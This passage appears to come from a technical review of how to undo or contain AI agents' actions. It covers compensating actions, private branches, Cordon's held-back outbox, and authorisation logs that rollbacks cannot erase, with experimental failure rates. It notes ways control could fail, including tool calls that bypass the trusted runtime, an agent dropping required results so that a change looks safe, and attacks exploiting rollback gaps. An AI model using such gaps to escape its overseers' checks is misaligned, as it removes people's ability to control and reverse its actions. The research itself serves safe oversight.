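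A 5% error rate may be acceptable for a draft document but not for payments. These errors are also hard to detect, because an agent that considers a notice irrelevant has no reason to mention it. Lyu and colleagues used a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and expect stronger models to make fewer errors, but did not test this.

CoAgent would also need changes before it could help the user in the discount example. It deletes the data needed to reverse an agent's actions once the agent commits, so if the agent had finished at 10:05, the user could not reverse its actions at 10:45. A product could keep the data longer, but CoAgent, like Planarian's proxy, would still not detect the colleague's direct edits and could overwrite them.

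### Choosing and ordering compensations

Undoing a whole task can take many compensations. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to teams of agents and pair each operation $T_i$ with a compensation $C_i$ in advance. If operation $T_j$ fails, the system runs

$$C_{j-1}, C_{j-2}, \dots, C_1,$$

in the same reverse order as Planarian. Chang and Geng give the example of a trip with a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the flight home is unavailable, this sequence cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order.

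Cancelling everything is often unnecessary, so SagaLLM also records which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions. After a failure, it uses these dependencies to determine which compensations are needed and in what order, then replans only the affected part of the trip. If there is a problem in Cologne, the traveller may be able to keep her hotel in Berlin.

SagaLLM stores confirmation numbers, cancellation rules and deadlines outside the model's context, because a compensating action may run long after the original booking. One of Chang and Geng's tests shows why a model's own account of past events is a poor basis for an undo. When DeepSeek R1 had to replan a wedding party's journeys after a traffic alert at 1:00 pm, its new plan sent a driver to the airport after the alert, although he had already arrived there at 12:40.

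Chang and Geng describe successful compensation as a return to the original state, but their compensations include cancellation fees, so the traveller would again have no bookings but would have less money. The experiments also involved only planning problems, such as a family dinner and the wedding, and no real bookings. They are evidence that stored state helps with replanning, but little evidence that compensations work on live services.

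### Missing, stale and harmful inverses

The main objection to this approach is that it depends on inverse actions, which can be missing, out of date or harmful themselves. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raised much of this early on in *GoEX*. They argued that people could supervise agents more easily by checking the results of actions than by approving each one in advance, provided they could undo the bad results. Their system pairs each action with an undo action, which a developer or the model writes.

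Some actions have no inverse, such as sending an email. For these cases, Patil and colleagues propose limiting the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. CoAgent's waiting rule is less restrictive, but under it an action waits only for other agents, not for a person to check it. In the discount example, if the first agent came first in the order, its email would go out immediately. The second agent's quotes would wait only until the first agent had committed.

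Other inverses are missing only because nobody has written them. Agents often act through shell commands, which don't declare what they change or how to undo it. Lyu and colleagues added a separate agent that builds tools on request and can read the target system but not change it. Over 71 cluster tasks, it built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and all 12 had an inverse that could run. This suggests many routine operations can be made reversible, although an inverse that runs does not necessarily restore everything.

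An inverse can also be correct when the agent acts but wrong by the time somebody uses it. GoEX tests model-written inverses by running the action and then the inverse on a small copy of the data, and checking that the copy is unchanged. In the balance example, "subtract 20" and "set the balance to 100" would both pass this test, but after the colleague adds 5, only "subtract 20" gives the right balance. A better test would include someone else's change between the action and the inverse.

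A wrong inverse can do new damage. Patil and colleagues point out that "delete Slack messages" is not a safe inverse of "send a Slack message", because the delete command may take the number of messages to delete, and a wrong number would remove other people's messages. GoEX records whether each new inverse worked, so a model should be "wrong at most once" about it. But even one wrong deletion may be serious, and a failed compensation can leave the rest of the sequence unfinished. For applications that need a guarantee, developers can restrict GoEX to actions whose inverses they have supplied themselves.

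It also helps to check, before reversing a change, that the data still contain what the agent wrote. Hermes does this for whole files, and a database could do it for single values. In the discount example, the system would reset the 39 discounts that are still at 15% and let a person decide what to do with the one at 20%. The check would not catch every dependency. If the colleague had seen the 15% and deliberately kept it for one customer, the value would still look like the agent's work alone.

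For databases, GoEX also offers an option that needs no inverse operation. It keeps the agent's transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the change, so the database can reliably discard a rejected change, but other users may have to wait for that decision.

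## The case for keeping changes separate until they are accepted

When GoEX keeps a database transaction open, the user can reject the change without an inverse action, because nobody else has read it or built on it. Some designers want the same protection for everything an agent does. They think the agent should work on a private copy or, where no copy is possible, that software should hold its actions until a person or an automatic check approves them.

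Ordinary transactions are poorly suited to keeping an agent's changes separate until they are accepted. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transaction left open for a long time forces the database to keep old versions of its data. Transactions also don't let an agent keep several alternatives side by side and merge the best one. Designers therefore use other methods, which differ between code, databases and outgoing messages.

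### A separate working copy in Git

A Git worktree is an extra folder with its own copy of a project's files. It shares the stored history with the main folder, so it takes less time and disk space than a full copy of the repository. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason why Vesper, a system in which several coding agents search for better algorithms, assigns each agent a worktree. A typical task goes like this:

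1. The harness creates a worktree and a new branch, a separate line of changes that starts from the current main version.
2. The agent edits files and runs tests in its own folder, while everyone else's files stay the same.
3. A reviewer looks at the differences between the branch and the main version.
4. If the reviewer accepts them, Git merges the branch. It combines the changes from both sides and reports a conflict where they overlap. If the reviewer rejects them, the harness deletes the worktree and the branch.

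A simpler alternative is to let agents share a folder and tell them not to interfere with each other. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compares this with keeping their changes separate on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, and Commit0-Lite, where they write software libraries. In the shared folder, a manager agent assigned different files to each of the other agents.

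| Test | One agent | Several agents, shared folder | Several agents, separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

PaperBench doesn't prescribe a file structure, which makes the work harder to divide in advance. On this benchmark, agents sharing a folder did worse than a single agent. Giving the agents separate worktrees avoided this, although the group needed about 168 iterations, compared with 67 for the single agent. The experiment is evidence that separation reduces interference, but it did not test rollbacks.

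A worktree separates only the project's files. If two agents' tests write to the same database, the agents can still disturb each other.

### Database branches

Some databases offer branches too. According to Neon's *Branching*, a branch of a Neon database initially shares all its data with the original, and Neon stores only the later differences. A user can create a branch from the database's current state or a past state without affecting the production database. The harness then connects the agent to the branch, the agent makes its changes and runs queries there, and the user inspects the result. If she doesn't want the changes, she deletes the branch.

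Keeping accepted changes is harder in Neon than in Dolt, a database modelled on Git. Ang and colleagues report that Dolt can show the differences between branches and merge them, but Neon can do neither. A Neon user would have to repeat the accepted changes on the main database, for example by running the same script again.

Dolt merges individual cells. DoltHub's *Conflicts* explains that a conflict arises when both sides of a merge set the same column of the same row to different values. Dolt stores the original value and both new ones in a separate table, and the user can keep either side's version or enter something else. Even after the user resolves every conflict, Dolt will not commit a merge that breaks a link between tables, for example by leaving an order whose customer no longer exists. DoltHub's *Previewing Merge Conflicts* (2025) introduced a way to preview conflicts before a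 merge changes the database.

Agents already use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

Current databases handle the most demanding uses poorly. Ang and colleagues tested several of them on five kinds of agent work, including software development, data cleaning and simulation, and none completed all five within two hours. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, partly because the researchers had to use Neon over a network. Neon's hosted service also allowed only 20 branches to run at once. But Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. These limits matter most when agents search through hundreds of alternatives. A company with one branch per task may never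 reach them. Nobody else was using the databases during the tests, so the results don't show how well a branch merges into a database that people keep changing.

### Holding outgoing actions back

Nobody can make a private copy of a colleague's inbox, but software can delay an email. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that does this for all of an agent's outgoing actions. It sits between the model and the tools and treats a whole task as one transaction:

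1. Cordon intercepts each tool call before it runs. If a tool cannot declare what it affects, Cordon blocks the call or records that it lies outside the protected area.
2. Changes to local files go into "shadow state", a private version of the workspace. The agent sees its own changes there, but the real files stay as they were.
3. Messages and requests that would change something elsewhere go into an "effect outbox". Each entry has a destination, a content and an idempotency key, an identifier that helps prevent Cordon from sending it twice.
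4. Cordon records which earlier results each change or message depends on.
5. It then checks the task as a whole. If the check passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

Cordon needs the dependencies because a harmful task can consist of steps that each look harmless. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to Slack. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are both routine, and the summary might not quote the key exactly. Only the chain from the log to Slack shows that secret information could leave the company.

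In slightly simplified notation, the condition for committing a task $T$ is

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(L),$$

where $E$ is the set of outgoing actions and $L$ the set of local changes. $C_t$ stands for what the user wants, what the agent has permission to do and what the company's policy allows, all at time $t$. Cordon can therefore commit only if the task satisfies these constraints, every outgoing action is still in the outbox and it can still undo every local change. Where the policy requires a person's approval, the approval covers one specific action for a limited time.

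### Cordon's results

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a risky action, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 in time. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the result is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but weaker evidence about risks that no rule covers.

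In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon rolled back the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the follow-up task succeeded every time. Git's ordinary restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the follow-up task always failed. Most of the differences remained because these commands ignore new files that Git isn't tracking. Also deleting the untracked files raised the success rate to 12 out of 15. The remaining failures came from changed file permissions, which Git does not fully restore.

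On the risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. It took 31.4 seconds when Cordon asked for approval and received it, and 23.6 seconds when Cordon rejected the risky actions, because many runs then ended early. Token use fell by 24–28%. Cordon made little difference to success on samples of ordinary tasks. The success rate on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, was 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and the rate on Terminal-Bench was 100% in both cases.

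### The discount example with a private copy

Suppose the agent in the discount example works on a Dolt branch and a buffer like Cordon's holds its email. At 10:00 it raises the 40 discounts to 15% on the branch, while the main database still shows 5%. The colleague makes her edits in the main database at 10:20. At 10:30 the second agent reads 5% there and sends ten quotes at that rate. When the user notices the mistake at 10:45, she deletes the branch and the local report and cancels the email. Neither the colleague nor the second agent saw 15%, so undoing the change doesn't disrupt anyone's work.

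The main database is now in the state that selective undo would have had to compute. The colleague also saw 5% when she offered 20%, so nobody needs to check whether the agent's mistake influenced her offer.

Keeping the changes separate has a drawback if the promotion was right. If the user accepts it at 10:45, Dolt merges 39 of the new discounts and keeps the phone numbers, which are in another column. It reports one conflict, where the original value was 5%, the colleague entered 20% and the agent entered 15%. The user can resolve that quickly, but ten customers have already received quotes with a 5% discount instead of 15%.

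The example also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. A general policy about secrets and mass deletions would not stop a 15% discount. The company would need a specific rule, such as requiring a person to approve any task that changes more than 20 discounts.

### Systems that nobody can copy or put on hold

Lyu and colleagues object that agents often work on live systems, such as production databases and active Kubernetes clusters, that cannot be copied. This is too broad for databases, since Neon can branch even a large one within seconds. The objection is stronger for clusters, because a copy would not receive the same traffic as the original, and its programs might still contact the same outside services. Most outside services give customers no way to make a private copy.

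Holding an action back doesn't require a copy, but the agent then gets no result. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent debugging a cluster, which has to apply a new configuration and see what happens before it can choose the next step. This is why CoAgent writes to the live system immediately. The same problem arises when an agent opens an account with a remote service and needs the account number for everything that follows.

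Holding works best for actions that come at the end of a task or whose results the agent doesn't need, such as most notifications. For the rest, an agent could rehearse on a test system and repeat the steps on the live one after approval, but the live system may respond differently.

### Merges that succeed and still break something

Many merges fail visibly. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) describes replaying the merges of 747 pairs of code changes that agents had proposed at around the same time. Git found conflicting edits in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. These conflicts take time to fix, but Git at least stops the merge until somebody resolves them.

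A merge without conflicts can be more dangerous than one with conflicts. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two agents working on a program that looks up prices in a database. One adds a cache of prices already looked up and changes the existing update function to clear the old price from the cache. The other adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes directly to the database. Both changes work alone, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But if the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program may still return 100 from the cache.

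To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues had an agent write code that used functions from Django, a web framework, while a script changed those functions on another branch. In 105 of 108 runs, the merged code failed tests that each change had passed alone. They also gave agents tasks from pairs of changes that Django's developers had already accepted, and only one of 834 runs failed this way. Neither figure measures how often this happens in everyday work, because the researchers designed the first set of tasks to fail, and the developers had probably made the changes behind the second set compatible during review.

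Private copies would not have prevented the canary error that Lyu and colleagues describe, in which one agent copied a faulty setting while another was repairing it. The two agents changed different objects, so their copies would have merged without conflict and left the canary on the bad image.

One remedy is to test the merged version as well as each branch before accepting the merge. This would catch the price error only if a test looks up a price, runs the bulk update and looks the price up again. Testing every combination also takes much more work when there are many agents. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a repository's history can help choose which combinations to test first. Another remedy is to tell agents about each other's changes. In Xia and colleagues' constructed tasks, a short message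 about the other change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. However, the message accurately described a finished change, whereas agents working in parallel may have only plans and half-finished code to share.

Tests also can't always show whether a merge respects what an author intended. Lyu and colleagues argue that a reviewer who sees only the merged code usually cannot work out why an agent chose a particular workaround. DoltHub (2026) suggests that an agent resolving a database conflict should put its proposed resolution in a separate table, with a written reason, for a person or a more trusted agent to approve. The written reason would give the reviewer some of the missing information, but the proposal is untested.

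### Ageing copies and late discoveries

The longer an agent works on a private copy, the more the original changes in the meantime. Neon can reset a branch to match its parent, but this overwrites the agent's changes. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a small database, for agents that run in a web browser, with a rebase operation that keeps the agent's changes and moves the branch's starting point to the latest version of the main data. However, a rebase doesn't update the decisions the agent based on the old data. If the agent had picked the 40 customers because of their recent orders, new orders could make the selection wrong, and somebody would still have to ask the agent to check it.

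Accepting changes quickly keeps copies up to date but leaves less time to find mistakes, and the protection ends once changes are accepted. Guo and colleagues note that Cordon and similar systems can cancel an action before its release but cannot undo it afterwards. If the user had accepted the new discounts after a glance at 10:01, the colleague and the second agent would have worked with 15%. At 10:45 she would have needed one of the other approaches, such as compensating actions.

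Discarding changes before they are accepted may not undo all their effects. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that switching or merging branches cannot take back an authorisation or a request that has already gone out. For example, if an agent uses a one-time approval while working on a branch, the approval remains used after the branch is deleted.

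## The case for a permanent record that every restart must respect

The fourth approach generalises from cases like the one-time approval that stays used after its branch is gone. It treats a rollback as a new event in a continuing history. The files may return to their 09:59 versions, but the approval, the payment and the email still happened. The system therefore keeps an execution record, a protected log of what it authorised and what the agent did. Rollbacks don't erase this record, and the system uses it to decide what may happen next.

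A permanent record is one way to meet the test of execution continuity, which requires everything that survives a recovery to fit into one valid run. Wu and colleagues recommend durable records of outside effects for this purpose, along with transactions and protection against repeated requests. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, argues that a rollback should have to obey the rules on authority, so that it cannot revive a permission the agent has already used. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

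### Logs that survive a rewind

Some systems already keep a permanent log. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that gives each agent an append-only log that only the harness can write to. To rewind an agent, L3M adds an entry that marks the boundary and restores the files from a separate journal. The model's next input leaves out the retracted entries, but they stay in the log. L3M does not undo anything that has left the machine, such as a web request.

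After a rewind, AgentRewind (Zhuang and colleagues) starts a new process that reads the earlier model responses and tool results from the log, so the calls before the checkpoint do not run again. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which does the same when a user starts an alternative run from the middle of an old one, and leaves the old run's log unchanged.

A rollback is supposed to undo the calls made after a checkpoint, but some of those calls may have had effects that it can't undo. Replaying the calls from before the checkpoint doesn't settle what to do about the later ones. Zheng and colleagues propose a method for deciding whether a particular restart is compatible with them.

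### One laptop and two suppliers

The main example is an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The school's policy allows one approval and a payment to one supplier, either L or R. The laptop may ship only after the payment. The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school approves the purchase, the agent chooses supplier R, and the runtime, the trusted software that controls the agent's tools, authorises the payment. The agent then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L and tries to merge the L branch into its current work.

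The restored workspace contains no record of the approval or the payment. A runtime that relied on it might ask the school to approve the same purchase again, or pay L as well as R.

To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues distinguish calls from actions. A call is a place in the workflow where the agent can use a tool, and an action is the operation that the call refers to, such as approving this particular purchase. Restoring the checkpoint creates a second approval call, but both calls refer to the same action. Let $D$ be the set of actions that the runtime has already authorised. It treats a call $x$ that refers to action $d$ as

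$$\begin{cases}\text{new}(x,d) & \text{if } d \notin D,\\ \text{reuse}(x,d) & \text{if } d \in D.\end{cases}$$

A new call adds an entry to the authorisation log and sends a request to the outside service. A reused call returns the stored answer, and the agent continues without contacting the school.

Under the policy, the copied approval has to reuse the earlier one. Write $r$ for reserving the budget, $a$ for the approval, $p_L$ and $p_R$ for the two payments, and $s$ for the shipment. The policy permits only the sequences $r\,a\,p_L\,s$ and $r\,a\,p_R\,s$ and their prefixes. At the restore, the log contains $r\,a\,p_R$. A second approval would make it $r\,a\,p_R\,a$, which the policy forbids, so the restored branch could not get past its first step. With reuse, the log stays at $r\,a\,p_R$ and the branch can continue.

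It can't continue to supplier L, however, because $r\,a\,p_R\,p_L$ is also forbidden. The runtime has to refuse any restart that must end with a purchase from L, even if the payment request to R is still waiting in a queue, because the method counts an action from the moment it is authorised. Cordon, by contrast, can cancel actions still in its outbox. If the school wanted to switch suppliers, it could presumably sign an extended policy that allows a refund from R followed by a payment to L. The method lets the school add to the policy during a task but doesn't let anyone delete entries from the log.

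### How the checker decides

The runtime must also track what the task is for. Zheng and colleagues use "result" to mean each way the task can finish, so buying from L and buying from R are two results. A result stays required until it is recorded as complete or the party that required it, here the school, signs its removal. Without this rule, an agent could make almost any change look safe by dropping the results that cause problems. If the agent proposes to keep only supplier L, every remaining call may comply with the policy, but the checker still rejects the proposal because the school has not agreed to give up R.

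When an agent asks for a restore, a fork or a merge, the method works as follows:

1. The runtime derives the new workflow from its own record and a rule registered in advance, and ignores the agent's account of what happened. It marks each remaining call as new or reused.
2. For each result, it lists every order of calls that would complete it, and removes the orders that break the policy, taking the existing log into account.
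3. It goes through each listed order one call at a time. At every point, including before the first call, each result that the workflow still leaves open must have a listed order that continues from there. If one does not, the checker removes the order it is examining.
4. It repeats step 3 until nothing changes, because one removal can leave another result with no way to finish.
5. If any orders remain, they become the rules for the agent's next calls. If none remain, the checker rejects the request and returns the list of removals with a reason for each. Another program can verify this list as a proof that no safe way to proceed exists.

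In symbols, let $B_0$ be the list after step 2, made up of pairs $(o,y)$ of a result and an order of calls that completes it. One round of step 3 turns the current list $B$ into

$$\Phi(B)=\{(o,y)\in B_0 \mid \forall z\preceq y,\ \forall o'\in \mathrm{Compat}(z),\ \exists (o',y')\in B \text{ with } z\preceq y'\}.$$

Here $z\preceq y$ means that $y$ begins with $z$, and $\mathrm{Compat}(z)$ contains the results that are still possible under the workflow's structure after the calls in $z$, whether or not the policy allows them. The final list contains every other safe set of orders, so the checker blocks nothing that it could safely have allowed.

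In a simple case, the agent forks right after the approval, when the log contains $r\,a$, to explore both suppliers. For each supplier, the only permitted order is payment and then shipment, and the first payment settles the choice between them, so the checker accepts the fork. If the policy had ruled out R, the checker would reject the fork instead of silently turning it into a purchase from L.

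### Two plans that are safe only apart

Zheng and colleagues illustrate step 3, the least obvious part of the method, with a software release. The workflow has to support normal releases, in which the agent gets approval and then deploys the software, and emergency releases, in which it deploys first and files a report afterwards. The policy permits both orders, so each plan is safe when checked alone.

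Both plans use the same deployment call, and the workflow itself doesn't fix when that call happens. The checker therefore starts with two permitted orders and removes both:

| Round | Orders on the list | Order removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve, deploy; deploy, report | Deploy, report | After "deploy", the normal release is still open but could finish only as "deploy, approve", which the policy forbids |
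| 2 | Approve, deploy | Approve, deploy | The emergency release is still required but has no order left |

If the runtime lets the agent deploy first, the normal release becomes impossible, and if it doesn't, the emergency release does. Checking the two plans separately would have missed this conflict.

In this workflow, deploying first does not select the emergency plan, because both plans share the same deployment call. If a developer gave each plan its own deployment call and made the plans exclusive, the first call would select a plan, and the checker should accept under the same rules. The verdict therefore depends on how the developer describes the task as well as on what the agent may do.

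### Why a list of calls and authorisations is not enough

Zheng and colleagues prove that a full log of calls and authorisations is sufficient only if it also links each call and each authorisation to an action.

Their proof compares two records with the same calls and the same possible actions. In both, the policy allows only one approval, and a restore produces a workflow in which one result needs two approval calls. In the first record, both calls refer to the same purchase, so the second call reuses the first authorisation and the checker accepts. In the second record, the calls refer to two purchases, so the result needs two approvals and the checker must reject. Without the links between calls and purchases, the two records look identical, so any checker would get one of them wrong.

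The wording of a call can't replace the link, because two calls that both read "approve purchase" may concern different purchases. The wording can also change while the action stays the same. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same first author, reports that agents word their requests slightly differently after a restore, so a payment service may treat a repeated payment as a new one.

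Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proves a similar result for workflows that pause until a person answers. Suppose the same answer arrives twice. If the second copy is an accidental duplicate, nothing should happen, but if the user wants a second branch, the approved action should run again. Without an identifier in the message to distinguish the two cases, no software can handle both correctly. Software that guesses at random will still be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

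Zheng and colleagues show that, besides the links, an exact checker needs the structure of the workflow with its required results, the progress and authorisations so far, and the version of the rules in force. For each of these additional requirements, they construct two records that differ only in that information but require different answers.

### One more call can change the answer

A verdict applies only to the record that the checker examined. Suppose the agent has two exclusive branches, L and R, one for each supplier, and asks the runtime to keep L. The checker accepts, but before the change takes effect, R makes its first call. The call reuses an approval the school has already given, so the authorisation log does not grow. However, the first call in either branch settles the choice between them, so the request to keep L is no longer valid.

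The runtime therefore checks again immediately before a change takes effect, and replaces the old rules with the new ones in a single transaction. If a tool call goes through before the replacement, the earlier verdict is out of date and the old rules stay in place. If the replacement happens first, the call's old permission is no longer valid and the runtime denies the call.

Software that doesn't make such a check in one step can run an approved action more than once. In Khan's tests, several processes answered the same pending approval at once, and in 36 of 40 settings the action ran once for every process. Sending the same answers one after another did not cause this. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before any step runs, so one process goes ahead and the storage layer rejects the other claims.

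### What was proved and what was tested

Zheng and colleagues checked the core of their theory in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The Lean proofs cover workflows with a finite number of calls in fixed orders. They show that the checker accepts exactly when a safe set of orders exists, and that safety continues to hold after any finite sequence of later calls. They also cover both outcomes of a race between a call and a rule change, and all six kinds of change: forks into exclusive or parallel branches, restores that replace the current branch or run beside it, and merges that select one branch or join both.

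Other results have only written proofs. These include the extension to workflows in which some calls can happen in any order, the theorem about what the record must contain, and the claim that the runtime behaves like an ideal machine that makes each change in one step. The researchers used OpenAI's Codex to help develop the theory, including the structure of the proofs, and say they verified the results themselves. The written proofs would benefit more from independent review than those Lean has checked.

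All 19 tests written for the paper passed, as did 62 tests of supporting components. For requests with 2 to 128 results, the checker took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds to accept and at most 5.51 milliseconds to reject, which is short compared with a model's response time. But the tests ran the checker on small constructed workflows, and the paper reports no trial with a working agent or a live service. It offers strong evidence that the method is logically sound and almost none about how often it would help or hinder in practice.

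### What the method requires of an agent system

The guarantee depends on every tool call passing through the trusted runtime, because a call that bypasses it leaves no entry in the record. L3M suggests that this is practical. In L3M, any operation that touches files, processes or the network needs a permission token, which the harness issues when the agent starts. This also applies to tools that the agent writes while working. An agent with an ordinary command line and open network access would not meet the requirement.

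The second requirement is harder to meet. Somebody has to register the possible calls, their orders and the acceptable results before the checker can use them. The registration check rejects any workflow in which the agent can repeat a tool call without limit and still finish. Much open-ended work has this form. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the tests, and keeps editing until they pass. A developer could set a maximum number of attempts, but the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of calls. Six calls that can happen in any order have 720 possible orders, which the checker listed in about 50 milliseconds, but ten such calls have more than 3.6 million.

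Registration doesn't have to be complete when a task starts. The runtime can add calls, rules and results during the task if the policy's owner has signed them, and it keeps all existing results possible. This works if new steps are rare and somebody is available to approve them. L3M is less strict and automatically accepts an agent's new tools if they stay within the agent's existing permissions. Those permissions limit what a tool can touch but don't record which results a task still needs, so they can't replace registration.

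Zheng and colleagues also assume that outside services either recognise repeated requests or can report what happened to earlier ones. Wu and colleagues point out that agents use many different services, some of which may do neither.

Purchases, approvals and software releases fit these requirements fairly well, because they have few steps and a company often has written rules for them. Debugging and research fit badly. A company could probably register only its payments and approvals and leave an agent's file edits outside the method. The guarantee would then cover the payments but would not ensure that the restored files match them.

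In the discount example, the record would contain the agent's database update and its email to the sales team. If the user rolled back at 10:45 and the restored agent reached the email step again, the runtime would recognise the action and return the stored answer, so the sales team would not receive a second copy. If the agent needed to send a correction, somebody would have to register that as a separate action. Like Planarian's log, the record would miss the colleague's direct edits, and the method leaves restoring data to other software.

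## How often partial rollbacks leave a system inconsistent

After a rollback, the restored parts of a system may not match the parts that were left unchanged. In a test of five current tools, this was the normal result for four of them, which may be too often for users to repair case by case. It is less clear how often the mismatch causes harm.

### Missing state and mismatched moments

In the earlier example of the vulnerable file, a rollback returns the file to its state before the fix, while the agent's context still records that the tests passed. This can happen for two reasons. The tool may have saved only the files, so the rollback left the context unchanged. Such a checkpoint has missing state, meaning that it lacks something the rest of the task depends on. Or the tool may have saved both but restored them from mismatched moments, the file from before the fix and the context from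 after the test. A larger checkpoint would prevent missing state but not mismatched moments, because in the second case the tool already has the right copies and only needs to restore the two that belong together.

As before, $K$ is the set of parts that the checkpoint covers. Let $P_T$ be the set of parts that the rest of task $T$ depends on. State is missing if $P_T \nsubseteq K$. A part $j$ outside the checkpoint causes an inconsistency only if its state after the rollback, $\rho_j$, differs from its state when the tool saved the checkpoint, so a settings file that never changes is harmless. Mismatched moments can occur even when $K$ contains all of $P_T$, because the restored states may not form a consistent cut.

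### A test of 1,735 runs

Wu and colleagues measured both problems, and three others, in *Safe to Resume?*. They used 347 traces, each the record of an agent's work on one task. Of these, 241 came from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, whose tasks here involved shell commands, database queries and a simulated household. Running every task with LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B gave 1,735 runs. Four agents did the analysis:

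1. The collector ran the task to the end and recorded every tool call, checkpoint and change.
2. The analyser worked out what each step read and changed. It marked a piece of state as relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, and it fixed these marks before any rollback.
3. The checker looked for possible failures. For missing state, it searched for later steps that needed something from before the checkpoint that the checkpoint did not contain and the agent had not rebuilt.
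4. The validator restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the tool's own rollback function. It confirmed missing state only if a relevant part came back in a different version from the one at the checkpoint. For mismatched moments, the restored parts had to contradict each other in a relevant way.

The researchers also checked every run by hand and found no errors in the results for mismatched moments. About 3% of the reports of missing state were false alarms, so the true rate is probably closer to 65% than the reported 67.2%.

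The table shows the share of runs with each failure. The percentages for individual tools follow from the paper's counts.

| Tool | Missing state | Mismatched moments | Outside state had changed | Replay went differently | Outside effect forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
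| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All five | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B had neither internal failure because its snapshot captures the sandbox's disk and memory together. This would not hold for an agent whose harness runs outside the sandbox.

LangGraph and CrewAI had no mismatched moments because they save all their own records at the same point in the run. This doesn't make them safer than Cline. Neither saves the workspace files, which most tasks depended on, so a conflict between those files and the context counts as missing state rather than mismatched moments.

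All 489 cases in which the files and the conversation ended up at different points in time came from Cline and Hermes, the two tools that save files and also change the conversation. Cline can restore the files or the conversation alone, and Hermes removes at most one conversation turn. If a Hermes user goes back five turns, the conversation can still include four turns about versions of files that no longer exist. AgentRewind's paired checkpoints avoid this mismatch, and Cline users who restore the files and the conversation together should avoid most of it too.

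### When the same steps give a different result

After a rollback, the agent repeats the steps that followed the checkpoint, and the model's output may differ. This caused the most common failure, at 67.7%, which can occur even when no part is missing or out of date. The validator ran these steps three times and counted a failure if a relevant result changed.

A different result after a rollback is often harmless, or even the reason for the rollback. It is dangerous when an approval or test result from the first attempt still counts in the second. Repeated attempts can also hide a defect. Wu and colleagues describe a release agent that runs a random sample of tests. The sample finds a defect, but the agent crashes before recording it. After the rollback, a new sample misses the defect, and the agent releases the program. If each sample had a 20% chance of missing the defect, the chance that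 at least one of five samples would miss it would be $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%.

Replays diverged most when the restored state left the next step open because it lacked the order of the steps, the criteria for success, or details of the installed software. Saving this information with the checkpoint should make replays more alike. But two fresh runs of the same task would also differ, and the study has no comparison without a rollback, so the 67.7% partly measures how variable the model is.

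### How much the rates show

The two internal failures are strong evidence about the tools' designs, because they follow directly from what each tool saves and restores. The exact percentages are less reliable as estimates for everyday use:

- Wu and colleagues tested one random checkpoint per run, after the task had finished. People usually go back to a moment just before a mistake. Another checkpoint in the same run might have given a different result.
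- DeepSeek-v4 was the only model, both as the agent and for reconstructing the traces.
- State counted as relevant if changing it could alter the outcome. A confirmed failure therefore doesn't mean that the resumed task went wrong.
- Few tasks sent messages, made payments or changed anything else outside the test environment, which largely explains the 2.3%.
- The overall rates give each tool equal weight. Without E2B, the rate of missing state would be 84%.

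Wu and colleagues also warn against using the table to rank the tools, because they save checkpoints at different points. They showed separately that an attacker can exploit such failures.

The experiments with Crab are a useful check because they measured whether tasks were completed correctly. When Wu, Chang and colleagues left out only the running processes, most of the replayed Terminal-Bench runs failed, but none of the SWE-bench runs did. When they also left out the files, only 9% of the SWE-bench runs were correct. The effect of missing state therefore depends on whether the task needs it.

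### When a reversal stops halfway

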